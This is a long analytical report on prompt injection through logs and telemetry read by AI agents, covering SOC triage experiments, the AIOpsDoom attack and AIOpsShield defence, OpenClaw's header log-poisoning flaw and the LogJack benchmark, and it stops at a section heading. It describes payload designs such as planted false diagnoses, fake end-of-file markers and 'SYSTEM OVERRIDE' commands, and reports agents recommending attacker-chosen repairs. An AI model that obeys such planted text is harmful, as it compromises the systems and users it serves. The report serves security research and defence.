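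Karanjai and colleagues also split payloads across several entries, so that a filter checking one entry at a time would process only fragments. The model receives the entries together and can join the fragments. The split payloads worked 76.4% of the time. A larger batch can therefore give an attacker more places to hide a payload, even though it diluted the payload in the Emerging Evaluations Project's test.

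Combining input filtering, a stricter prompt and output checks reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, leaving a success rate of 8.4%. This rate is not directly comparable with Pandey and Bhujang's 11.8% because the two studies used different models, payloads and definitions of success. In both studies, however, a sizeable share of attacks still succeeded against defences of this kind, which matters when an attacker can send thousands of requests for free.

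### Newer models and plausible excuses

The best evidence on recent models comes from *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), which simulated the logs of a large technology company and had two Google models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4, decide which security alerts to close. The prompt, much like Pandey and Bhujang's constrained mode, told the models to treat every field as untrusted data and answer in a fixed format.

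Fixed instructions in the logs had very little effect. When every field that the attacker could write contained a payload, the payloads led flash-lite to close one attack and keep open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none and rated the poisoned cases as more serious. For these models, a crude payload is more likely to draw attention to an attack than to hide it.

Canale then used another language model as the attacker. It wrote text for the fields an attacker controls and tried again if the alert wasn't closed. Flash-lite closed 22% of the alerts on the first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 17% on the first attempt, and three more attempts didn't raise that figure. These figures exclude attacks whose alerts the models had already closed without any planted text.

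The successful texts made excuses for the suspicious activity, such as calling it a debugging session that the operations team had approved or giving a maintenance ticket number. Warning the model to treat log fields as data does not help much here, because the excuse is false data rather than an instruction. The model would have to check it against another record, such as the list of real tickets.

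An outside attacker would usually do worse than the 56%, because someone sending requests to a company's website does not normally learn what the SOC's assistant concluded. The first-attempt rates are therefore the better guide. Most attempts also backfired, with the models calling the activity malicious more than 80% of the time. The attacker could use the User-Agent field, but all the successful texts that Canale prints were in other places, such as command lines and written justifications. Many of those fields are open only to someone who already has some access.

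Gemini 4's results also come from only 24 alerts, so 17% is four alerts. When Canale added a rule that the model could close an alert only if it was very confident and the alert's risk score was not too high, the attacker's success rate fell to 8% (two alerts) for Gemini 4 and to 30% for flash-lite.

The models missed more attacks through their own errors than because of planted text. In a separate run without payloads, flash-lite closed 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it part of an attack, and Gemini 4 closed 21. A SOC that measures only how often payloads succeed could overlook this more common failure.

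Canale's logs were simulated too. A commercial SIEM may shorten a long User-Agent string, rename fields or rearrange them before an assistant reads the logs, which could break a payload or leave it untouched. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, describes testing which fields pass through a production SIEM intact and which of the agents behind it those fields can steer. Its abstract does not name the agents or give any success rates.

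## Operations agents that accept a planted diagnosis

The models in these SOC tests mostly labelled and described events. Companies also use agents to fix problems and keep their websites and internal systems running, so a planted sentence can lead these agents to change a live system.

The industry calls this work AIOps, short for AI for IT operations. Dario Pasquini, the lead researcher on the main study of attacks against it, says in CyberWire's *Attack of the automated ops* (2025) that the term first appeared in 2016, when it mostly meant using machine learning to spot anomalies. Now it usually means a language model that responds to incidents. If an online shop goes down, the agent searches the telemetry for the root cause, then fixes it or proposes a fix. Pasquini's team targeted these agents because their administrator-level privileges let them install software or reroute network traffic,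 which a chatbot usually can't do.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells one such agent, now called Ops Agent. It became generally available in spring 2026, according to InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* (2026). According to AWS's product page, the agent starts investigating when an alarm or ticket arrives and compares telemetry with recent code changes. It then proposes an exact operation, with steps for undoing it, and runs nothing until a person approves. AWS also quotes a manager at Amazon Ads whose team has begun experimenting with extra agents that take the diagnosis and ship a fix on their own.

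### An attacker with no access

Pasquini and colleagues at RSAC Labs and George Mason University released their study as a preprint in August 2025 and revised it for the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked research agents running in a benchmark, not the AWS product, and gave the attacker very few capabilities.

The attacker is an ordinary visitor to a public website. They have no privileged access and do not know which model the agent uses, which parts of a request the servers log, or whether a person must approve repairs. The attack requires only that the target use an operations agent, have a public interface, and include text from that interface in at least some of its telemetry. Almost any company that uses such an agent to monitor its website would meet these conditions.

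The study also assumes that the defender has not anticipated this attack. That was reasonable in 2025, when Pasquini found that none of the earlier papers on operations agents considered that telemetry might contain untrusted text. Because of this assumption, the main results show how the attack performs against unprepared systems. The researchers tested defences separately.

This attacker has less control over what the agent reads than most people who attempt indirect prompt injection. Someone who plants instructions on their own web page controls the whole page, but a visitor to somebody else's website cannot edit its logs. The visitor has to find an action that causes the servers to write a new log entry and copy the visitor's text into it.

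### Getting the text into the telemetry

Failed requests usually end up in the logs, so the researchers built a tool called AIOpsDoom that produces them in bulk. Its first component, a crawler, records the requests a browser makes while somebody uses the site, and lists the places that accept input, such as search boxes, login forms and shopping carts.

The second component is a fuzzer, a program that sends malformed input to see what happens. It takes each request on the list and puts the payload into the headers, cookies and form fields, normally changing one value at a time, so a request with ten changeable values becomes ten requests. It also adds made-up fields and requests pages that do not exist, sometimes with the payload in the address in case the server logs only that. Finally, it shuffles the requests so that every kind has a chance of being near the end, because agents often read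 only the most recent telemetry.

The User-Agent string is one of many fields that the fuzzer fills in. Pasquini and colleagues do not break down their results by field, so the results don't show how well the header would work alone. It would not have worked in one of their three test applications, because the only text an attacker could get into the telemetry there was the address of the requested page.

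The attacker benefits from triggering an alert because it activates the agent. The researchers set their monitoring to raise an alert after more than 100 failed requests in a minute, and the fuzzer's errors alone were enough. The agent then searched for the cause of the errors in the logs, where the attacker had just planted a false one. Some agents instead start work from a support ticket or on a fixed schedule. If the agent runs on a schedule, the attacker leaves the errors in place and waits.

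### A false cause with a harmful repair

The payload gives a plausible reason for errors that the attacker has just caused, then recommends a repair that seems to follow from it. For example, it might attribute failed page requests to an incompatibility between the web server and the database, and recommend going back to an older version of the server. Once somebody installs that version, the attacker can break in through its known security hole.

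The explanation is more convincing if it names software that the target really uses. An outsider can identify some of this software by scanning the server to see which programs respond and what versions they report. The researchers had a language model write explanations based on the scan results, the alert they expected to trigger and the harmful change they wanted. The fuzzer also added short labels that presented the text as a hint or a solution. The researchers observed that these labels helped, particularly against more capable models, but they give no figures for the attack without the labels.

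Pasquini and colleagues call this technique adversarial reward-hacking. Reward hacking is an old problem in AI research, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. In the CyberWire interview, Pasquini gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dust. It could score very well by repeatedly dropping and collecting the same dust while the house stays dirty. In the adversarial version, the attacker creates the shortcut. The agent has to find a cause and a repair, and a planted log entry contains both, so the agent can skip reading everything else.

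The name is a bit loose, since the agent receives no rewards while it investigates an incident, and the attack is closer to planting false evidence. But the name does show how the attack differs from an order to ignore previous instructions. Such an order conflicts with the developer's request, and a trained model will usually follow the developer's request. A false diagnosis creates no such conflict, because an agent that accepts it is still trying to explain the errors and fix them, as the developer asked. The fake maintenance tickets that fooled security models in Canale's tests worked in much the same way.

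### The attack on SocialNet

One of the test applications was SocialNet, a small social network made of more than twenty separate services. When the researchers ran AIOpsDoom on it, 120 requests left 29 telemetry records containing the attacker's text. Among the requests was an attempt to follow another user, with the payload in place of the user's name. No such user existed, so the application logged an error, shortened here:

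```
[error] Follow(): Follow Failed: User: [PLANTED TEXT] is not
registered, client: 171.124.143.226, request: "POST /api/user/follow/…"
```

In this demonstration, the attacker used the payload to blame the 404 errors on the web server's supposed lack of support for the current version of SSL, the encryption used for secure web connections. The recommended fix was to add a software repository that the attacker controlled and upgrade the server from it, which would let the attacker supply any code they liked.

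The agent used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It first checked the metrics for network errors, dropped packets and memory use. In its reasoning, printed in a preprint by Pasquini and colleagues, it noted that none of these showed a clear anomaly and that it should look at the logs next. On its fifth step it read the web server's logs. It then treated the planted explanation as an established finding and proposed submitting the result. In its final report, the agent gave the attacker's explanation as the cause and told the operators to add the attacker's repository.

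The agent also looked up the web server's exact name and version, which the attacker had not written, and added them to the false diagnosis in its report. The researchers saw this in other runs too, and it worries them because true details make a false report more believable. They describe these details as not publicly available, which seems doubtful for this one, since a payload in another of their tests names the same version. An engineer who checked the version would still find it correct, and might trust the rest of the report a little more.

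The diagnosis was poor. A server can send a 404 error only after it has received the request, which it could not have done if the two sides had failed to agree on encryption. There is also no reason for an error about following a non-existent user to include advice on upgrading the web server. An experienced engineer with time to think would probably notice both problems, but engineers tend to have little time during an incident.

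The researchers also ran all three applications in working order, so the attacker's requests were the only problem, and the correct conclusion was that somebody was sending a lot of bad requests. This probably helped the attack, because the agent had an alert to explain and the only ready-made explanation in the telemetry was the attacker's. During a real outage, the agent would have to weigh the planted cause against evidence of the true one. The researchers did not test that situation.

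### How often it worked

The full evaluation used AIOpsLab, a benchmark from Microsoft for agents that handle IT incidents. It covered two agent designs, two models, three applications and three harmful repairs. ReAct is a common design in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, while Flash adds supervision of the workflow and lessons from past failures. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials. These counts come from the detailed results of Pasquini and colleagues in the preprint:

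| Trials | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| All | 162 of 180 (90%) |
| ReAct agent | 82 of 90 (91%) |
| Flash agent | 80 of 90 (89%) |
| GPT-4o | 86 of 90 (96%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 76 of 90 (84%) |
| SocialNet | 58 of 60 (97%) |
| AstronomyShop | 55 of 60 (92%) |
| HotelReservation | 49 of 60 (82%) |
| Repair: install an older, vulnerable version | 56 of 60 (93%) |
| Repair: add a malicious software repository | 53 of 60 (88%) |
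| Repair: weaken a security setting | 53 of 60 (88%) |

An attack counted as successful if the agent submitted the repair that the attacker wanted. Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, compared the submitted repair with the attacker's, and the researchers checked 20 of its decisions by hand and found no mistakes. The 90% therefore measures how often the agents produced the harmful recommendation, not how often a company would end up with a compromised server, which also depends on whether a person or another program carries out the recommendation. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a survey from November 2026, blurs this distinction a little by describing the attack as having steered agents into compromising their own clusters, the groups of machines they manage.

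The choice of application made a clear difference. HotelReservation, a booking system, was the one that recorded only web addresses. These cannot contain spaces and some other characters, so the software replaces those characters with codes. This left the payload badly garbled in the telemetry, but it still worked four times out of five.

AstronomyShop, an online shop, had much more telemetry that outsiders could not influence. The fuzzer produced only about 5.5 affected records per 100 requests there, compared with about 75 at SocialNet. The SocialNet demonstration, with 29 records from 120 requests, was well below that average, and the paper does not explain why. In four of the five failures at AstronomyShop, the payload never reached the agent. Ordinary log entries thus gave some protection, as they did in the Emerging Evaluations Project's test, but not much, because an agent searching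 for errors tends to find the ones the attacker made.

The model results only weakly support the researchers' conclusion that smarter models are safer. GPT-4.1 resisted the attack ten more times than GPT-4o, but seven of those were at HotelReservation, where the payload was garbled. On the other two applications, the attack succeeded 58 times out of 60 against GPT-4o and 55 out of 60 against GPT-4.1, a difference that could easily be chance. Perhaps GPT-4.1 was mainly better at disregarding text that looked broken. The two agent designs differed by only two trials, so Flash's extra supervision seems to have helped very little.

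OpenAI has since replaced both models several times, so a rate measured on them is weak evidence about an agent that a company would buy now. Canale's results with newer Google models suggest that a current model would accept a planted explanation less often, though they come from a different task. The attack would also have improved, since an attacker can use a newer model to write the explanations.

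Two smaller tests varied how the agent was started. Both used Flash with GPT-4.1, the combination that had resisted the attack best overall. The attack succeeded in 11 of 15 trials when the agent ran on a schedule with no alert. It succeeded in all ten trials when a burst of failed logins triggered the alert and the payload offered an explanation for failed logins. The samples are small, but they indicate that the attack does not depend on one particular kind of alert.

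### Ordinary injections and the tools that detect them

Pasquini and colleagues tested how much the false diagnosis mattered by repeating the attack with ten ordinary prompt injections collected from the internet. They kept the delivery method and the harmful repair, and changed only the wording around the repair. They ran the test on SocialNet with a ReAct agent and GPT-4o, the easiest target in the main evaluation.

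None of these attacks worked. The agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of runs, and in one printed example it recommended rate-limiting requests and reviewing firewall rules. It ignored the payload and diagnosed something else in 42.9% of runs, and ran out of steps in 3.6%. This is consistent with Pandey and Bhujang's results for direct overrides on labels.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to ordinary injections, though. Several of the ten are tricks meant for chatbots that would look strange in a server log, including a complaint about a delayed order, a request for help with a novel and an invitation to play a character without morals. The test shows that well-known tricks fail against an operations agent, but a short command disguised as routine maintenance might have worked better than any of them.

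The researchers tested three prompt injection detectors. PromptShields is a commercial service from Microsoft, Prompt-Guard 2 is a small open model from Meta, and DataSentinel is a research method that trains its detector against simulated attackers who adapt to it. Each detector examined every line of text that the system returned to the agent.

PromptShields and Prompt-Guard 2 missed every payload, and DataSentinel missed 85%. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean text, but the first two flagged nothing in any text.

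Koetzle and Pasquini, in *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, argue that these products miss the false diagnosis because it is too different from the attacks in their training data, not because they are broken. That seems right, but the problem would be hard to fix with more training, because real logs and tickets contain plenty of sentences that give a cause for an error and suggest a repair. To tell a false diagnosis from a true one, a detector would need information about the state of the server. The detectors may be good at catching ordinary injections, but the agent resisted those without help.

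DataSentinel's 15% might have some value as a warning. AIOpsDoom plants its text in many records, so a security team alerted to any one of them could investigate before approving a repair. But the alert would not keep the other records from reaching the agent. Shah has since run several providers' guardrails on cloud logs.

### Replacing the attacker's words

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues propose, removes every value that it identifies as one an outsider could have written, without checking whether the value is malicious. It does this before the agent receives the record. This is stricter than the keyword filter in Pandey and Bhujang's tests.

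AIOpsShield first finds the values that an attacker could control. Before a company puts its operations agent into service, the tool runs AIOpsDoom's crawler and fuzzer on the company's own application, using a unique harmless word, called a canary, in place of the payload. It then searches all the logs, metrics and traces for the canary, including copies with different capitalization or in a common encoding. An attacker could put a payload anywhere the canary appears.

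The tool next makes a template for each kind of record that contained the canary. A language model writes a regular expression, which is a pattern for matching text, to separate the record's fixed wording from the parts that vary. The model names each variable part, such as a timestamp, error code or username, and the tool marks the part with the canary as untrusted. A real payload will not look much like the canary, so the tool also gives the model five versions of the record with random characters in place of the canary. If the pattern does not match all five, the model must try again. Records in a strict format such as JSON already have separate named fields, so the tool can make their templates without a pattern from the model.

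Once the agent is in service, AIOpsShield sits between it and the telemetry. Whenever the agent asks for data, the tool compares each record with its templates and swaps the untrusted values for neutral labels. A failed login with planted text in two fields would change like this:

```
Before:  User login failure: User: [PLANTED TEXT] is not
         registered, referrer: "[PLANTED TEXT]"

After:   User login failure: User: User#12 is not
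         registered, referrer: "Referrer_url#16"
```

A browser's User-Agent string would become something like USERAGENT-42. The same value always receives the same label across investigations, so the agent can still tell that one user failed to log in fifty times or that every error came from the same browser. It can also see the time, the service involved and the error code. Many faults start inside the system, with a wrong port number or a missing database account, and what a visitor typed into a form seldom helps to find them. The original logs do not change, so an engineer can still look up the value behind User#12.

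Parameterised queries provide roughly the same separation for databases. The separation is possible here because software writes most log records from fixed templates. A chatbot that answers questions about web pages could not do this, because the untrusted text is what the user is asking about.

### How good is the evidence for the defence?

The setup produced 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. The researchers then repeated their attacks, and none succeeded, because AIOpsShield had replaced every payload before the agent could read it.

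This is a good result, but the attack and the defence shared a crawler and a fuzzer. If the crawler misses some way of getting text into the logs, AIOpsShield will have no template for it, and AIOpsDoom will not attack through it. The test shows that the replacement works for the entry points the tool can find, but not how many others there are.

Pasquini and colleagues reply that the defender has the advantage in this search, because a company can read its own source code and add any entry points that the crawler missed, whereas an outsider has to guess. This is a fair point when the defense is first set up. But an attacker needs only one entry point that the company missed, and each new version of the application may log something new, so the company would presumably have to repeat the setup with every release.

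In the preprint, Pasquini and colleagues wrote that AIOpsShield fully prevents direct attacks through telemetry if the company implements it properly. They were more careful in the conference version, where they acknowledged that nobody can guarantee the automatically written patterns for every possible input and recommended that a person check them. They also acknowledged that some applications may write records with no regular structure for a template to capture.

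There is less evidence that diagnosis still works with AIOpsShield. The researchers ran the Flash agent on 12 AIOpsLab tasks without any attack, three times each with the shield and three times without it. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the shield and 17 with it. The researchers reasonably treat this difference as negligible, since one extra failure could be luck.

However, the 12 tasks involved only two faults, a wrong port number (eight tasks) and a missing database user (four tasks), and a visitor's text would not help to find either. The agent also failed five of the tasks in all three runs under both conditions, so AIOpsShield could not have made those results worse. Those five include every task labelled "analysis", which appears to be the benchmark's name for diagnosis. The agent succeeded only on tasks that involved noticing, locating or repairing a fault.

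The test gives some reassurance that AIOpsShield does not interfere with routine work, but almost none about the step that the planted text targets. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* summarises the defence as blocking the attacks "without hurting normal performance", but 12 tasks are too few to support that claim.

### Faults and attacks that it would miss

Some faults do depend on what the client sent. Suppose a shop's checkout page fails in one old version of a browser. The agent would see only that requests labelled USERAGENT-42 fail every time and others do not. It could report this pattern and leave an engineer to look up the label, but it could not work out by itself that the browser was out of date. A crash caused by an unusual character in a customer's name would be even harder to diagnose, because the label hides the character.

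A program might safely restore some of this information by reading the User-Agent string and passing on only a browser name and version number from a fixed list, which would leave no room for an attacker's text. The study does not try this. A forged header could still name the wrong browser, but that is a much smaller problem than a planted repair instruction.

Converting the labels back to the original values is also risky. In the preprint, Pasquini and colleagues describe restoring these values in the agent's finished report to help the reader. If the reader is another agent, the report delivers the payload to it. They therefore advise companies to turn this feature off when a second agent carries out the repairs. The arrangement that Amazon Ads is experimenting with, in which one agent diagnoses the problem and another ships the fix, would need this precaution.

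AIOpsShield covers only telemetry. An attacker who can submit a support ticket may be able to put the same false diagnosis there, and one who installs a malicious tool for the agent can feed it text that the setup never examined. Pasquini and colleagues say that these stronger attackers call for additional defences. In the interview with CyberWire, Pasquini suggests running the agent's actions in a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can affect, and having a person confirm any high-stakes operation.

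An attacker can also mislead an agent without writing any words. The labels hide the content of the failed requests, but the attacker still chooses how many to send and to which service. A flood of errors at the checkout page might convince an agent to restart the checkout service or roll it back to last week's version. The attacker could not dictate a particular repair this way, so the danger is smaller, but they might still cause some disruption.

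*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents for network and IT operations, recommends checking any claim in one kind of telemetry against other kinds and against independent measurements. This could help with both problems. In the SocialNet demonstration, the metrics showed nothing wrong, and a test connection would have shown that the server's encryption was working. The agent had a command line and could have run that test before submitting the repair.

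## OpenClaw: connection headers written unfiltered to the agent's own logs

The operations agents in those tests read logs written by other programs. OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, also reads its own logs. Until February 2026, anyone who could reach the assistant over the network could write text into those logs.

### An assistant that debugs itself

OpenClaw is open-source software that connects a language model to a person's messaging apps, files and online accounts. The user chooses the model, which is not part of OpenClaw. Users write to it on apps such as WhatsApp or Signal, and it can answer email, browse the web and run commands. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) traces the project to November 2025, when it was called Clawdbot. It became Moltbot after a trademark dispute and took its present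 name on 29 January 2026. Within weeks, more than 200,000 people had starred it on GitHub, the site that hosts its code.

A central program, the gateway, passes messages to the agent and passes the agent's commands to the computer that runs them. Other programs connect to the gateway over WebSocket, a protocol that keeps a two-way connection open. Each connection starts as an HTTP request, so it can carry headers such as the User-Agent and the Origin, which names the website that opened the connection. A client other than a browser can put any text in either header.

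The security company Eye Security installed OpenClaw on a spare Mac Mini and had trouble setting it up. According to Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026), the researchers asked the assistant for help, and it consistently worked out what they had misconfigured by analysing its own logs and running processes. When the researchers looked at the same logs, they found thousands of warnings, some containing User-Agent values from outside clients.

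### A log entry without a login

The warnings came from connections that closed before the gateway had finished setting them up. A simplified entry looks like this:

```
closed before connect remote=203.0.113.7 origin=[PLANTED TEXT]
host=… ua=[PLANTED TEXT] code=…
```

The gateway normally requires a password or token, but it wrote this entry even if the client never supplied one, so a stranger only had to open a connection and drop it. According to GitHub's advisory *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm, 2026), the gateway copied both headers unfiltered into two places, the message and the record's structured fields.

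Eye Security found it could send almost 14,800 characters this way, or roughly 2,500 English words. Most payloads in the earlier cases were a few sentences long.

By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so the attack required the owner to have opened it to the network. Eye Security cites more than 10,000 reachable installations found through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. The attacker then had to wait for the user to ask for help with a problem that led the agent to read its logs. People who ask for such help often have connection problems, which makes the agent more likely to read a warning about a failed connection.

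If the agent did follow the planted text, the damage could be serious. According to OpenClaw's security guide, the agent can run commands on the user's computer without approval unless the user tightens the settings. Sandboxing those commands is also optional.

### The failed attack

Eye Security wrote a short program to test the attack. It put the payload in the Origin header, not the User-Agent, and arranged it in this order:

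```
[FAKE END OF RECORD] [FAKE END OF FILE] [PLANTED INSTRUCTIONS]
[FAKE END OF FILE] [FAKE START OF A NEW RECORD]
```

The fake markers, like the punctuation in Tenable's payload for Gemini Cloud Assist, were meant to make the instructions look separate from the header. The instructions were about 13,000 characters long and came from a file written as an OpenClaw skill. Skills are instruction files that teach the agent new tasks, and the agent treats them as trusted when it loads them normally.

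The researchers then asked their agent to debug the installation in a sandbox. It read the log and warned them that the payload might be a prompt injection attempt. It made no outbound connections and took no other action on the attacker's behalf.

Eye Security credits OpenClaw's "guardrails" for this, but it published only a warning in the agent's chat window as evidence. The model may have recognised the attack when it read the log, without a separate classifier. Eye Security did not name the model, so it is hard to know whether another user's agent would have done the same.

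The attack probably failed. The researchers wrote that they could not "reliably" make the agent follow the instructions. This could mean that it occasionally did, but they describe no success and do not give the number of attempts. Kerkhofs (2026) gives a shorter account in *Log poisoning in AI agents*, writing that the agent detected the attempt and refused to act on it.

The payload was also conspicuous. An Origin header normally contains a short web address, but this one contained thousands of words of instructions between fake file markers. A short, false explanation for the failed connections might have worked better, as it did against the operations agents that Pasquini and colleagues tested, but Eye Security does not report trying one.

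### How much does one failure prove?

Eye Security still called the flaw an indirect prompt injection risk, because a determined attacker with enough time could write something more convincing. That prediction is speculation, but results from other attacks make it reasonable.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack agents built on 13 leading models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user. There were 8,648 successes, about 3% of attempts. A single attempt would therefore most likely have failed, as Eye Security's test did, even though other attacks worked.

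The model made a large difference. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, a page of advice for users, cites success rates from the competition of 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need about 140 attempts for an even chance of at least one success against the first model and about eight against the second. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures and a model that resists one payload will probably resist similar ones. Still, the comparison shows that a few failed attempts establish little, especially when the model is unknown.

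Attackers can easily test payloads on OpenClaw, unlike on a company's SOC assistant, because OpenClaw's code is public. They can install a copy, try payloads against several models and send only the ones that work, though they would still have to guess the victim's model and settings.

Those settings may matter a lot. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenClaw, 16% against one of its variants and 55% against another. The tests covered many kinds of attack, so these figures don't estimate how often poisoned logs would succeed. But they suggest that a refusal by one installation is weak evidence that a differently built one would also refuse.

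### What the patch changes

Eye Security suggested cleaning or removing the headers before logging them, limiting their size, and designing agents not to read raw logs containing untrusted text. OpenClaw's maintainers adopted the first two suggestions for these log entries and released the fix in version 2026.2.13, before Eye Security published its report on 17 February.

The code change, pull request 15592, is OpenClaw's *Gateway*. It passes five values through a new cleaning function: the User-Agent, the Origin, the Host, the forwarded address supplied by a proxy, and the reason given for closing the connection. The function does the following to each:

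- It replaces control characters, such as line breaks, with spaces.
- It replaces invisible formatting characters, such as those that change the direction of text, with spaces.
- It reduces each run of spaces to one and removes any at the ends.
- It cuts whatever remains to 300 characters.

The cleaned values go into both the message and the structured fields, so the full payload does not survive in the second copy.

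The length limit would have been the main protection against Eye Security's payload, because cutting it off at 300 characters would have left hardly any of the planted instructions. The new function does not remove the payload's line breaks, which the researchers had written as visible characters because the gateway rejected headers with real ones. It also leaves quotation marks and curly brackets in place.

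A short payload would pass through unchanged. Three hundred characters is about 50 words, and an ordinary browser's User-Agent uses fewer than half of those characters. An attacker could use the rest to blame the failed connections on a security setting and recommend turning it off. They could also spread a longer message over several headers or connections, much as Karanjai and colleagues split payloads across log entries. Nobody has published a test of such a payload against the patched version.

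A stricter length limit would not help much, since a persuasive sentence can be shorter than a genuine User-Agent string. The gateway could instead replace the headers with neutral labels, as AIOpsShield does, but the agent would then find it harder to identify which program was failing to connect.

The maintainers left the agent able to read its logs, which is a useful feature. GitHub's advisory recommends that users treat logs as untrusted during AI-assisted debugging and not automatically carry out instructions found in them. It also recommends restricting access to the gateway and limiting header sizes at a proxy server in front of it.

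In the current version, a planted entry does not stay available for long. According to OpenClaw's *Logging*, the program deletes dated log files after 24 hours, and its log-reading command fetches 200 lines at a time by default. An attacker can get around this by sending the same request every day.

### A low score, with assumptions

GitHub's advisory rates the flaw as low severity, with a score of 3.1 on the same scale on which Log4Shell scored 10.0. The score is raised by the fact that an attacker can reach the flaw over a network without logging in, but the attack is also complex and needs a user to do something first, which lowers it.

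The assessment also assumes that a successful attack would reveal no confidential information, interrupt no service and make only minor unauthorised changes. This may even overstate the harm Eye Security demonstrated, but it understates what could happen if the agent obeyed the payload, because the agent may have access to the user's email and command line. If the damage in all three categories were rated high and everything else stayed the same, the score would be 7.5, which counts as high. The rating therefore depends mostly on whether it should reflect the failed test or what a successful attack could do.

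The maintainers' advisories are not consistent about this. Another advisory, GitHub's *OpenClaw* (2026), appeared a day later and describes a flaw that put the name of the current folder into the agent's prompt without cleaning it. An attacker who could get OpenClaw to run in a folder with a specially written name could add instructions to the prompt. The advisory does not describe a working attack either, but its score of 8.6 assumes high damage. The two scores use different versions of the scale, and the folder name enters the prompt without anyone asking to see a log, but these differences hardly seem enough to explain the gap.

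PointGuard AI, which sells protection against such problems, rates the header flaw 6.2 out of 10 on its own scale in *OpenClaw Log Poisoning Enables Indirect Prompt Injection Risk*. It scores exploitability at 7, although the laboratory attack had failed. The company bases that score on whether attackers are using a threat or researchers have only demonstrated it in a laboratory.

### Is an open path enough?

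There are good reasons not to count every route by which untrusted text reaches the model as a vulnerability. An assistant that reads email, web pages and documents has to read text from strangers, some of which will contain instructions. If every such route counted, no useful assistant could be free of vulnerabilities, and a list of them would not help anyone decide what to fix first. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 security advisories for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, which is a lot of work for a project that calls itself a "labor of love" and has no budget for paying researchers.

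The 8 February version of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* (2026) excluded prompt injection and exposure to the public internet from its scope. Eye Security's report involved both. OpenClaw's later security guide has a slightly narrower exclusion. It rules out prompt injection attacks only if they don't also get past a login, sandbox or other security policy. This approach assumes that the model will sometimes be fooled, and relies on limiting what it can do afterwards.

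Other companies have also asked for more than proof that planted text can reach an agent. OpenAI's bounty programme (2026) accepts reports of planted text hijacking an agent only if the attack works at least half the time, so Eye Security's attack would not qualify. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that the vendor declined to treat instructions in a file name as a security issue because it expected another feature, Workspace Trust, to deal with them.

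The header flaw looks like a way around an access control, even though the model refused to follow the instructions. The best argument for this view comes from OpenClaw's own rules. The security guide tells users to decide who can talk to the agent before they worry about how well the model resists manipulation. By default, the agent ignores a stranger's direct messages until the owner approves the sender. The flaw let the same stranger put 14,800 characters in front of the agent without approval. The text arrived in a log entry, but a language model reads log entries as well as messages.

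Users of an email assistant know that strangers can write to it, but someone asking for help with a broken connection has no reason to expect a stranger's text in the program's own log. Suwansathit and colleagues found the same mistake in several other parts of OpenClaw, where developers had built a path for information and overlooked that the model might treat it as an instruction. If developers waited for a working attack before fixing each path, users' safety would depend on which model they had chosen. The danger is more than theoretical, since in GhostJacking a blocked web request led an agent to change DNS records.

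The maintainers could patch the flaw without settling this question. GitHub's advisory classifies it as CWE-117, the old category for log forging, and unfiltered headers of almost any length are a defect even in a log that only people read. The fix took a few dozen lines of code and users lost almost nothing, because few people need more than 300 characters of a failed client's User-Agent. An open path to the model seems reason enough to make such a small change. It is harder to decide whether the flaw also deserves an urgent warning. A working attack, or at least a more determined attempt at one, would be much better evidence on that point than the size of the header.

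## LogJack: planted commands in cloud logs

Eye Security's failed attack on OpenClaw used one payload and a model the company did not name. In April 2026, Harsh Shah, an independent researcher, ran a much broader test. His benchmark, LogJack, gives a debugging agent cloud logs containing planted commands and records whether the agent tries to run them. The agent issued the planted command in 0% to 86% of trials, depending on the model.

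### Forty-two items and eight models

LogJack has 42 items, of which 32 carry an attack and 10 are harmless controls. Shah stored them in a real account on AWS, in five categories:

| Category | What it contains | Attacks | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudWatch logs | Messages from applications and services | 13 | 4 |
| Error reports | Incident notes kept in AWS's store for settings | 6 | 2 |
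| Build output | Messages from tools that build and test new code | 6 | 2 |
| CloudTrail events | A record of actions in the AWS account | 3 | 0 |
| Lambda logs | Messages from small programs that run on request | 4 | 2 |

Most of the planted commands would give an account more permissions, copy data out, change a setting or create a resource. Six attempt remote code execution, which means running code of the attacker's choice on the victim's machine.

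Shah wrote the payloads by hand in three styles. The obvious ones contain a marker such as "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". The disguised ones present the command as the documented repair for an error, with the number of a made-up runbook (a company's written procedure for handling incidents). The obfuscated ones split the command across lines or bury it in structured data. A disguised log entry has this order:

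```
ERROR [time] [service] [ordinary error message]
[MADE-UP RUNBOOK NUMBER] [PLANTED COMMAND]
```

The agent had three tools for reading the test data and two for acting, one of which accepted any shell command. The test software intercepted every command from the acting tools without running it. A trial lasted up to eight turns and ended early if the agent issued a dangerous command.

Shah used three system prompts. Under the "active" prompt, the agent could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The "passive" prompt added an instruction to report findings and not execute fixes. The "encouraged" prompt instructed the agent to execute a fix as soon as it found one. Shah tested each model on each item five times under each prompt, for 160 attack trials per model and prompt.

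### How close is this to a header attack?

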